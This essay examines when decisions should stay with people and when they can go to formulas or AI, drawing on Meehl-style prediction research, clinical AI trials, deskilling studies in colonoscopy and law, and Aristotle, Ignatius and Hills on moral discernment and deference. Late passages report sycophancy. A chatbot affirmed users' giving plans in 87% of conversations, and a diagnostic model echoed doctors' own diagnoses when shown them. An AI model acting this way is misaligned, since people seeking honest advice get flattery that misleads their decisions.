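In a 1941 study, Wittman predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy by adding up 30 ratings from their social histories and psychiatric examinations, using weights she had chosen by judgement. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, her scale was right about 90% of the time and the psychiatric staff were right 52% of the time. Among the 139 who didn't improve, the figures were 85% and 49%.

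Grove and Meehl then summarised a much larger review of 136 studies, covering medical diagnosis, parole, job performance and many other outcomes. They counted one side as better only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The full report, published by Grove and four colleagues in 2000, reclassified one of the formula's 64 studies as about equal, changing those counts to 63 and 65. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their experience and training made little or no difference.

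Much of the formula's advantage comes from consistency. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test's 11 scales, then gave both the clinician and the model new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. This counts against the view that tacit knowledge keeps judgement out of a machine's reach. Goldberg could recover each clinician's weighting from their answers without asking them to explain it, and the model then applied that weighting the same way every time.

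Kuncel (2013) similarly concludes from earlier reviews that people collect information well but are worse than an equation at combining it into a decision. The usual proposal assigns these roles the other way round, with AI preparing the information and humans deciding. Wittman's raters formed impressions of the patients, and arithmetic turned those impressions into a forecast. If accuracy were all that mattered, her arrangement would often be better than the usual one.

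The argument is limited because these studies tested predictions, and a decision usually involves more than a prediction. An equation can estimate an applicant's university marks, but the committee still has to decide whether the scholarship is meant for people who will get high marks.

The other limit is that language models lack the consistency that helps a formula outperform experts. Everett and colleagues found that their system could suggest different diagnoses when different doctors entered the same case, and the marking tools that Mühlhoff tested gave identical essays very different marks. A hospital could run the model several times and combine the answers, but it would have to test whether the result beats its doctors, because Meehl's 20 studies can't settle that.

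### The broken leg

Meehl recognised an exception. If an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his doctor says he broke his leg this morning, any sensible person would disregard the equation. It doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have shown up in the data.

In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout turn Meehl's findings into a "Golden Rule": for problems of social prediction, formulas are at least as reliable as human experts when both use the same evidence. The broken-leg case is consistent with this rule because the doctor has evidence that the equation lacks. That evidence is also unusually good, since anyone can check whether the leg is broken, and a broken leg almost settles the matter. A feeling that the professor has seemed tired lately can't be checked in the same way and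 wouldn't settle the matter.

People tend to see too many exceptions to a formula. Paul Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula make more wrong corrections than right ones. When a clinician and a formula disagree on a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of them is right, so overruling improves accuracy only if the clinician is right in more than half of the cases she overrules, however good she is at the rest. For example, suppose a formula gets 80 cases in 100 right and a clinician overrules it in ten. Being right in six of those raises the total to 82, while being right in only four lowers it to 78.

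Hospitals can now measure how often doctors reject an AI system's findings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery. The radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected about half and others almost none, which suggests that at least some were overruling the AI too often or too seldom.

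Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing an embolism that the AI system had not found. In 54% of these follow-up scans, the radiologist and the system agreed that there was no embolism. Some of the original diagnoses were presumably mistaken, but treatment or time may also have cleared some real clots. The fall in rejections may mean that radiologists learned the system was usually right, or that they stopped checking, as people with automation bias do.

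Language models change the broken-leg case. An equation has no place to enter an unexpected fact, but a user can tell a language model about the leg, and the model will revise its forecast. The person's advantage is now knowing about the leg, rather than being able to reason about it. The scholarship applicant's teacher has this advantage if he knows that she was nursing her father. Once he writes it in his reference, the committee and the AI system both have that information.

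### People and AI together

If people and AI systems know different things, the two together should do better than either one alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores.

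People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI system (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better (*g* = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision.

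Two tasks from a single experiment show the pattern. The last column below shows how often at least one partner would be right if their mistakes were independent. For the hotel reviews, this is 1 − (0.27 × 0.45), or about 88%.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | If people always knew which to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

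Both combinations could have done better than either partner alone, but only the one looking at birds did. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If that is right, a human check works least well where people most need the AI system's help. Showing people explanations or the system's confidence made no significant difference on average.

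Creating something, such as a text or an image, went better than choosing between options. The average gain on creative tasks (*g* = 0.19) could still be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. This somewhat supports using AI for drafts, though people can still make a bad decision based on a good draft.

Most of these older experiments involved AI systems much weaker than today's. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several newer trials that tested doctors with language models. It reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in a first trial by Goh and colleagues. In a second, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

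The trial of 70 clinicians mentioned in the Social Europe essay was a response to the first of these. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and criticise both. The doctors had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Two other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had produced them.

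Part of the rise from 75% to 82% when AI gave a second opinion may have come from doctors simply thinking again. The 75% comes from the first answers of the same 43 doctors, before they consulted the AI system, and no group reconsidered its answers without AI. The 85% for doctors who saw the AI system's opinion first comes from a separate group of 27. Their three-point lead over the second-opinion group could be due to chance, but their 8.9-point lead on the final diagnosis and next steps was statistically significant.

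Consulting the AI system second improved the doctors' scores on those two parts in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%. These doctors were therefore much better at changing their minds than the clinicians Meehl worried about. But the AI system alone averaged 87%, slightly but not significantly above both groups of doctors who used it. The trial therefore gives good grounds for preferring a doctor with AI to one without it, but no grounds for thinking that the doctor improved on the AI system.

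The second opinion was also less independent than the researchers intended. When the prompt included the doctor's three diagnoses, the system's own list contained all three in 48% of the cases the researchers checked, compared with 3% when the prompt left them out. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore get the system's answer before sharing her own view.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of this kind and also found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone, though they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. Better decisions also may not make patients healthier. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a study, published in June 2026, of more than 9,600 patients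 at 16 clinics in Kenya. AI support improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

### Which judgements competence keeps human

Competence gives little reason to leave a forecast to people when it combines many weak cues and the outcome eventually becomes known, as when predicting whether a borrower will default or a student will get good marks. Kahneman and Klein agree that algorithms should replace loan officers' judgement, even though Klein is the more sceptical of formal methods. Simple formulas were already making such forecasts better than people decades before language models existed. Anyone who wants a parole board to keep its decisions therefore needs a reason based on standing or formation, or has to show that the board is deciding more than whether the prisoner will reoffend.

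The case for human judgement is much stronger where a person has facts that the AI system lacks. The written cases in the trial by Everett and colleagues already included the complete history, examination and test results. A doctor on a ward has to obtain these herself, and she may notice that a patient winces when he sits down. Her advantage shrinks each time someone records such facts, connects a camera or lets the system question the patient, and it lasts longest for facts that nobody thought to ask about.

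Experts may also be better at noticing that a case is unusual. Kahneman and Klein regard this as a mark of real expertise and want people to keep supervising algorithms in case conditions change. A formula built before a new disease appeared will still produce a forecast for a patient who has it. But a current AI system may detect that the symptoms match nothing in its training. Hospitals therefore need to test doctors and AI systems on unfamiliar cases before assuming the doctors will do better.

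On other tasks, people keep the judgement because they currently score higher than the AI, and the list of these tasks can shrink without anyone noticing. The people who classified birds improved the results because the AI system was right only 73% of the time. If the system had been right 95% of the time, the same people following the same procedure would probably have made the results worse. A hospital that gave its doctors the final say because they outperformed the software in 2022 has to repeat the comparison with the software it uses now.

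Medicine may soon have many such cases. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, Emanuel and colleagues wrote in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than doctors at five basic cognitive tasks, even when the doctors use AI. They expect it to work autonomously in some parts of medicine by 2030. Physical procedures will still need clinicians.

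For some judgements, nobody can tell who judges better, because nothing settles which answer was right, as Robbins argued about the label "suspicious". No later event will show the scholarship committee whether it chose the most deserving applicants. After twenty years of awarding scholarships, the committee may therefore have become more confident without getting any better at recognising who deserves one.

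## Whether people who defer keep the ability to judge

Suppose an officer decides appeals about welfare benefits with advice from an AI system. On her own she is right in 85 cases out of 100, and the system is right in 95. Unless she has information the system lacks, she will be right more often if she follows its advice whenever they disagree. After ten years of this, she might be right in only 70 cases out of 100 on her own, even though following the advice was the better choice in every appeal.

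The law professor Thomas A. Smith argues in his essay *The Death of Judgment?* that rationally deferring to AI again and again over a career may weaken the abilities people need to keep meaningful control (presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency*, 2026). He considers cases in which the AI's advice is reliably better than the person's own judgement and deferring to it is often rational. These are harder than the cases most writers on AI and decisions worry about, in which machines make mistakes.

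Institutions can speed this up by demanding reasons only from people who depart from the recommendation. If the officer has to write a page explaining why she rejects the advice but can accept it by clicking a button, she will tend to accept it even when she has good reason to doubt it.

Losing practice also gives her more reason to keep deferring. At the start, she would get ten fewer decisions right in every 100 if she decided alone. Once her own accuracy has fallen to 70%, she would get 25 fewer right.

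Smith thinks that urging people to think for themselves can't solve this. Immanuel Kant gave that advice in 1784 to people he thought remained immature because they lacked the courage to think without someone else's guidance. The officer doesn't lack courage, and if she followed the advice, she would decide more appeals wrongly, which would harm claimants. Smith concludes that preserving judgement is a problem of institutional design.

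One reason an officer's decline in judgement matters, even if the system's advice is better than hers, is that people have to notice when it stops being better, for instance after a change in the law. A bank can do this by counting how many borrowers default, which takes no skill in judging borrowers. For appeals, the only way to check whether a decision was correct is to ask experienced officers who have studied the case. If those officers have deferred to the system for years, their agreement with it is weak evidence that it is right.

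In 2015, the philosopher Shannon Vallor raised a related concern, which she called "moral deskilling". Green's *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* defines the term as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of practice. Vallor compared it with what happened to machinists when factories automated their craft. She was describing a risk rather than making a forecast, because she thought technology could also improve people's moral skills.

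### How juniors learn to judge

The officer at least had a skill to lose. A trainee who starts work alongside the AI system may never acquire it.

*Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) describes how lawyers usually learn. A junior drafts a memo, a senior lawyer corrects it heavily, and the junior rewrites it. She learns from the corrections because they apply to choices she made. If an AI system wrote the draft, she sees which sentences were wrong but never finds out what she would have written.

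Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026), in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, point out that organisations never had to plan how junior staff would learn judgement, because they learned it by doing work that somebody had to do anyway. Now that AI can do much of that work in minutes, training them becomes a separate cost. A firm can avoid the cost by hiring experienced people whom other firms have trained, but this stops working once most firms do it.

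Lawyers worry that relying on AI weakens juniors' judgement. The consultancy Positive Group and its research partners interviewed 16 leaders of large commercial firms, one of whom said there was now less need to go and question the sources (Legal Cheek, *Junior lawyer development at risk as AI takes over volume work*, 2026). In a LexisNexis survey of nearly 900 UK lawyers, 72% considered deep legal reasoning and argument the biggest gap in juniors' skills, and only 2% thought AI strengthens learning (Legal Cheek, *Research suggests AI is impacting junior lawyers' judgement*, 2026). These are opinions about junior lawyers, though, and neither study tested whether juniors reasoned better before AI.

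### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known measurement of experts losing skill comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that detects possible growths during the examination, but they still did some colonoscopies without it. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared the unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the AI with those from the three months after.

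Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they were not beginners who had failed to learn.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and something else may have changed over the winter. The share of women among the patients fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate, since the doctors found adenomas more often in men. Other differences could have lowered it. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviewed the research on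 clinicians and found no direct evidence of lost skill apart from this study.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

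| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so the result for that group is less certain. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma.

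Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unassisted work got worse, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a hospital whose software is down for a month, but it would not help the benefits officer, who uses her software every day. The experienced Norwegians also did no better with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

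The colonoscopy studies make Smith's worry plausible, but they do not show how large the effect on judgement would be. Spotting a growth on a screen is very different from weighing an appeal, and the Polish study covers six months, while Smith's argument is about effects over a career.

### Experiments on learning with AI

Most other experiments test whether people learn less when AI helps them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version designed to guide students largely removed the harm.

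Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that using AI lowered people's scores on later problems they solved without it, within 15 minutes. Adults solved 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then everyone solved three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In a second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six (71% against 77%).

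The evidence on giving up is weaker. In the second experiment, people who had used AI skipped 10% of the final problems and the others skipped 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who had asked the AI for answers did worse than those who had asked for hints, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may already have differed.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result with essays. In the study, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write about it. Half of the rooms allowed AI. Students in those rooms scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher and wrote better unaided essays on the topic.

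Most of these students had asked the AI to explain things. The few who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays at first but had no advantage a week later. They made up only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, so this part of the result is only weak evidence.

The students who could use AI also said they had spent a smaller share of their time writing, but they learned more. Reports of reduced effort are therefore poor evidence of reduced skill. The same caution applies to a small study by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which people writing essays with ChatGPT showed the lowest brain activity. That activity was recorded during the task, so it doesn't show what the writers could do later.

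*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes a randomised study by Barcaui in which undergraduates who studied with unrestricted use of ChatGPT remembered less after 45 days than those who used traditional methods.

Two trials in law come closer to professional judgement. National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?* describes one in which about 100 law students synthesised a set of legal sources, with or without AI, and then worked on a client's problem without it. Those who had used AI for the synthesis did better on the problem. The researchers think this was because their earlier work was better, so the result may not mean they had become better at reasoning. When all the students later used AI to revise their memos, weak memos tended to improve, but strong ones often got worse.

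*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer trial in which 133 patent lawyers worked with or without an AI drafting tool for three months, then all reviewed a patent application without AI. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* reports that the tool improved the later unaided work of lawyers with at least seven years' experience but not, on average, that of juniors.

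The experienced lawyers got better, which counts against the simplest version of the deskilling argument. The findings fit the concern about apprenticeship more closely, because the juniors' drafts had improved the most while they had the tool. A partner who looked only at the drafts would have thought the juniors were learning fastest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, quotes Autor's warning to young professionals about an "illusion of competence".

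However, only 24 juniors did the final review, and seven of them had worked without the tool, according to the Korean summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). With so few people, the trial can't rule out a real gain or loss for juniors. Google also paid for the trial, and 42 of the 133 lawyers didn't complete it.

### Writing, calculators and obsolete skills

People have worried about this kind of loss since at least Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells a story about the god Theuth, who offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus answers that people who trust written marks will stop using their memories and will seem wise without being so.

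Thamus was probably right that writing would weaken memory, as few people today could recite an epic. But writing also let people check a contract years later and follow a proof too long to remember. Calculators weakened mental arithmetic but gave pupils time for problems with more realistic numbers. In *Offloading Ourselves*, Boyd accepts that people have shifted mental work onto objects since the stylus and tablet, and compares AI to an electric bicycle, which can take a rider further or let her coast.

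The comparison with writing has a limit. Someone using a calculator still decides what to multiply, and someone reading her own notes still decides what they mean. Someone who asks an AI system which applicant is most deserving has handed over that judgment too. But an AI system can answer questions, which Socrates complained a written text can't do. Most of the students who learned more with AI in the essay experiment had used it to ask questions.

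People who use AI also need new skills, such as asking for the best case against a recommendation, but these may depend on the old ones. Perhaps the experienced patent lawyers could learn from the tool's drafts because they already knew what a good application looked like.

Some skills aren't worth keeping. Doctors once diagnosed diabetes by tasting urine, and patients are no worse off now that medical schools don't teach this. But a skill is worth keeping if people need it to catch the system's mistakes.

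### Making time for practice

People can practise judging without acting on the result. The benefits officer could write her own decision on one appeal in 20 before she sees the advice, then follow the advice if it convinces her. The claimant gets as accurate a decision as before, and the officer finds out at once where she and the system differ. This removes much of the conflict between accuracy and practice. It is also the kind of solution that follows from Smith's argument, because it changes the procedure instead of urging her to be brave.

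Practising without AI takes time, though. Suppose an appeal takes her 20 minutes with AI and two hours without. Twenty appeals with AI take 400 minutes, and adding one unaided decision brings the total to 520. Practising on 5% of the cases adds 30% to her working time, and a manager with a backlog will be tempted to cut it. Nobody knows whether one case in 20 is enough, and she may rush a decision she knows won't count. The department could also ask for written reasons in a random sample of the cases where she accepts the advice, so that agreeing isn't always the easy option.

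Law firms can train juniors in a similar way. Legal 500's *AI Is Changing How Lawyers Learn. That Can Be A Good Thing* (2026) suggests mock objections, and sets of documents in which AI has planted confidential material for juniors to find. It also points out, fairly, that juniors' struggles before AI did not always build judgement. But it warns that a firm may lose a chance to teach if the hour AI saves goes straight into the next assignment.

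### Which judgements need practice

Like the argument from competence, this one gives people little reason to keep making loan forecasts themselves. It is also a weak reason for people to keep making judgements that experience never improved, because they have no skill to lose. Even where the argument applies, it supports having enough people practise regularly, but doesn't require a human to decide every case.

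Legal Theory Blog reports that Smith relies on a different reason for a stronger conclusion about officials. People who decide their own affairs may weigh how much taking part is worth to them, but a judge may not, because the litigant has a claim to a decision from an office that can be held accountable for it. The judge must therefore adopt the machine's analysis as her own and not merely sign it. This is a standing reason, and practising on other cases would not satisfy it. But the two reasons are connected, because a judge who can no longer assess the analysis can't adopt it.

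Smith also warns that before any official exercises judgement, the system that prepares the record may already have determined which questions arise. An officer who practises on AI summaries learns to choose between the options in them, but she has to practise on the original files to keep the ability to notice what a summary has left out.

Another reason to keep practising moral judgement is that people need it when they have no time to ask for advice. A manager might let an AI system handle every staff complaint, and it might handle them well. But if an employee stops her in the corridor, close to tears, and asks whether he was treated fairly, she has to answer without its help.

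## Discernment

Discernment is seeing what matters in a particular situation and what it calls for. In religious use it also means seeking what God asks. The manager in the corridor has to notice within seconds what the employee is really asking for, which might be an explanation, an apology, or just reassurance that he still has a job.

Other cases leave time to ask for help. Suppose a nurse notices that a colleague has twice signed for drug checks he never made. His wife has just left him, no patient has come to harm, and he is her friend. She asks an AI system whether she should report him.

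She could use analysis to find out what hospital policy requires and which checks he missed, and prediction to estimate how likely he is to do it again. Taste is a matter of what she likes, and she may find informing on a friend distasteful without thinking it wrong. Discernment might be realising that the second signature matters more than the first, because he wrote it the day after promising her he would stop, or that what she has been calling loyalty is mostly fear of what the other nurses will say.

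### Practical wisdom and the discernment of spirits

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, as the ability to deliberate well about how to live and act. Rules can't supply it, because people act in particular cases. Anyone can get angry, he writes, but it is hard to be angry with the right person, to the right degree and at the right time. No formula settles how much anger is too much, so a person has to perceive it. That takes experience, which is why he thought a young person could be an excellent mathematician but not practically wise.

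Practical wisdom also needs good ends. Aristotle uses "cleverness" for the ability to find the means to any end, good or bad. A clever nurse could work out how to report her friend anonymously, or how to hide his mistakes. To be wise she must also want the right things, and people come to want them by acting well until it becomes part of their character. Someone who has always covered for her friends may not even think of the patients.

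In 1521, Ignatius of Loyola, the Spanish soldier who later founded the Jesuits, was recovering from a cannonball wound. He spent hours imagining what he would do to win a noble lady, and other hours imagining himself living as the saints had. Both daydreams pleased him at the time, but he noticed that the first left him dry and discontented afterwards, while the second left him cheerful. He came to believe that different spirits were moving him.

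Ignatius of Loyola's *Spiritual Exercises* (1548) gives rules for telling good spirits from evil ones. Consolation is an inner movement towards God, with growing faith, hope and love, though it may come with tears. Desolation is darkness, restlessness and loss of hope. A person in desolation should not change a decision she made before it began. Someone going from bad to worse should distrust comfort and take a stinging conscience as a good sign. Comfort can mislead a devout person too, so she should look at where a train of thought began and ended.

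The nurse could spend a few days imagining that she has reported her friend, then a few days imagining that she has kept quiet, and notice how she feels each morning. A believer may find God's guidance in this, and a nonbeliever could still learn about her own motives. But feeling calm doesn't show that a choice is right, since people have felt at peace after doing terrible things.

### The argument that AI cannot discern

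1. Discerning what a situation calls for takes a conscience, lived experience or a stake in the outcome.
2. AI systems have none of these.
3. So AI systems can't discern.

The Catholic Church's most developed statement on AI and conscience is in paragraphs 97 to 100 of *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), an encyclical (formal letter) by Pope Leo XIV. According to *AI*, an article in the Vatican's newspaper (Tornielli, 2025), the earlier Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* holds that AI is a tool that can't replicate moral discernment. Responsibility therefore stays with the people who design and use it.

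An essay in Public Discourse uses a version of this argument against Catholic chatbots, which answer questions about faith and morals. It argues that prudence, its term for practical wisdom, depends on having faced fear, made mistakes and learned from them. A chatbot has done none of this, and it doesn't care about the person asking, as a friend or confessor would. The essay adds that even a chatbot that never erred would lack authority, because the Holy Spirit doesn't guide its output. That is a standing reason, but it will persuade only people who share the belief.

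The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gives a secular version in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning", meaning calculation with representations, and thinks they are extraordinarily good at it. He reserves "judgement" for deliberation by someone who is committed to getting the world right and to acting responsibly in it. A reckoning system could compare the nurse's account with the policy and rank her options, but nothing would be at stake for it if the account were false. Smith leaves open whether a machine could ever have judgement. He worries that people impressed by reckoning will start to expect nothing more from each other.

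The three requirements in the first premise need separate tests. Aristotle valued experience because it teaches people about particular cases, and a language model has learned from accounts of more workplace dilemmas than any nurse could live through. But *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that first-person experience is important for moral understanding, and a nurse whose colleagues once reported her may know something she couldn't have learned by reading. However, people also give advice well beyond their own experience. A priest who has never married can help a couple, perhaps because he has been lonely and ashamed in other situations.

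Having a stake in the outcome can make discernment worse. The nurse might go to someone outside the ward because that person has nothing to lose. Ignatius wanted people to become "indifferent" before an important choice, meaning free of attachment to either option. The nurse needs to care about getting the answer right, which is different from standing to gain or lose by it.

The argument is strongest for the last of these, conscience, or Smith's commitment. An AI system's words are poor evidence that it cares, because it learned them from people who did. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had GPT-4o argue both sides of everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. When told to argue for keeping the promise, the model wrote that doing so would build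 trust. When told to argue for breaking it, the model wrote that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would understand. This looks like Aristotle's cleverness, though a barrister with a conscience can also argue either side.

A second experiment tested what an AI system recommends when nobody tells it which side to take. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT-5.5, others with another participant. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it chose to donate the full £97 in all 20 trials. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

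Adjusting the advice to the person could be wise. Aristotle points out that the right amount of food for a champion wrestler is too much for a beginner. Similarly, someone behind on the rent should probably give less to charity. But the model may simply have moved its advice towards what each person already wanted. Maier and colleagues found that it affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, which makes this second explanation more likely.

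Even if AI systems can't discern, it doesn't follow that their advice is bad. The argument would also need the premise that only someone with discernment can give good moral advice.

### How people rate AI moral advice

Several studies have compared AI moral advice with advice from people. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing that some came from GPT-4. They rated GPT-4's evaluations more highly than the human ones, which were weak competition because undergraduates had written them. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to the model's style.

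Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared an AI's advice with that of a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. According to Landes and colleagues' account of the study, people rated the AI's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to remove the difference in style. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example and had it answer 20 letters that the newspaper had published after the model's release. The raters included clergy and academics who work on ethics, as well as business students and members of the public. They scored the two sources almost equally on a seven-point scale of usefulness. When people saw both replies without labels,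 they chose the AI's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison.

In a larger experiment with 642 people, one group saw only the letters and said they would want an AI adviser for 27% of them. A second group saw both replies with labels and found the AI's more useful 47% of the time. A third group saw both replies without labels and found the AI's more useful 54% of the time. The gap between the last two groups shows that people rate advice lower when they know it comes from AI. The rise from 27% is harder to interpret because the first group was asked whom they would consult, while the others were asked which reply was more useful.

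These ratings measure how useful advice seems, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that people were judging the writing along with the substance. For four letters, including one about moving somebody's unattended belongings on a beach, people chose the AI less often once they had seen its reply. Appiah had said clearly what to do in these cases, while the AI's advice was more abstract. Saying what a situation calls for is the part of giving advice that takes discernment, though four letters and a model from 2023 are limited evidence that AI is worse at it.

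A book of proverbs can give good advice without having discernment. GPT-4 did more than a book can, because it gave fitting answers to letters it had never seen. This ability is closer to what Aristotle calls comprehension than to practical wisdom. Comprehension is the ability to judge well what somebody else describes, while practical wisdom also directs what a person does. The studies are reasonable evidence that AI systems have something like comprehension, or at least give the answers it would produce.

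But someone who writes to a newspaper has already done much of the discerning. She has noticed a moral problem, decided which facts matter and left out the rest. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that they mainly check whether a model matches human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. In these tests, the AI system judges cases that people have already prepared. A better test of discernment would give the system a week of messages and records from the nurse's ward and see whether it noticed the signatures without being asked.

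### Believing it because the AI said so

Even if an AI system could discern, and did it better than the nurse, there might still be something wrong with her concluding from its advice alone that she should report her friend.

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012), the philosopher Robert Howell imagines an app that answers moral questions, and he assumes its answers are true. He points out that nobody minds depending on a phone for directions, but that many people would object to typing in a moral question and adopting the answer. By deference he means holding a belief because someone else holds it, so someone who asks for advice and comes to see the reasons for herself has stopped deferring.

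Howell distinguishes three kinds of moral deference. If the nurse relies on the AI system to tell her how often missed checks lead to overdoses, her deference is empirical, and he sees little wrong with it. If she values both loyalty and safety and asks which should come first here, her deference is derivative, because the answer rests on values she already has. If she asks whether loyalty to friends matters at all and adopts the answer, her deference is foundational. He finds this kind the most troubling because the nurse adopts a value that is not grounded in her other beliefs and feelings.

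In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) gives a different explanation of what goes wrong. She says that someone who understands why an action is right can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and reason from the facts to the conclusion, and can do the same in similar cases. People usually have to acquire these abilities by practice, as they learn to swim, and can't get them just by being told the answer.

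Hills gives two reasons why this understanding matters. It contributes to the nurse's formation by helping her judge the next case correctly, and it affects the moral worth of what she does now. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. The same would be true of a nurse who reports her friend solely on an AI system's recommendation, even if she never faced such a choice again.

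Hills doesn't object to taking advice and assessing it critically, and she accepts that some people do better to defer. The philosopher Karen Jones gives the example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist, even when he can't see why. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding (2013)*, accepts that testimony doesn't give understanding, but argues that this doesn't mean people would do better to disregard reliable testimony.

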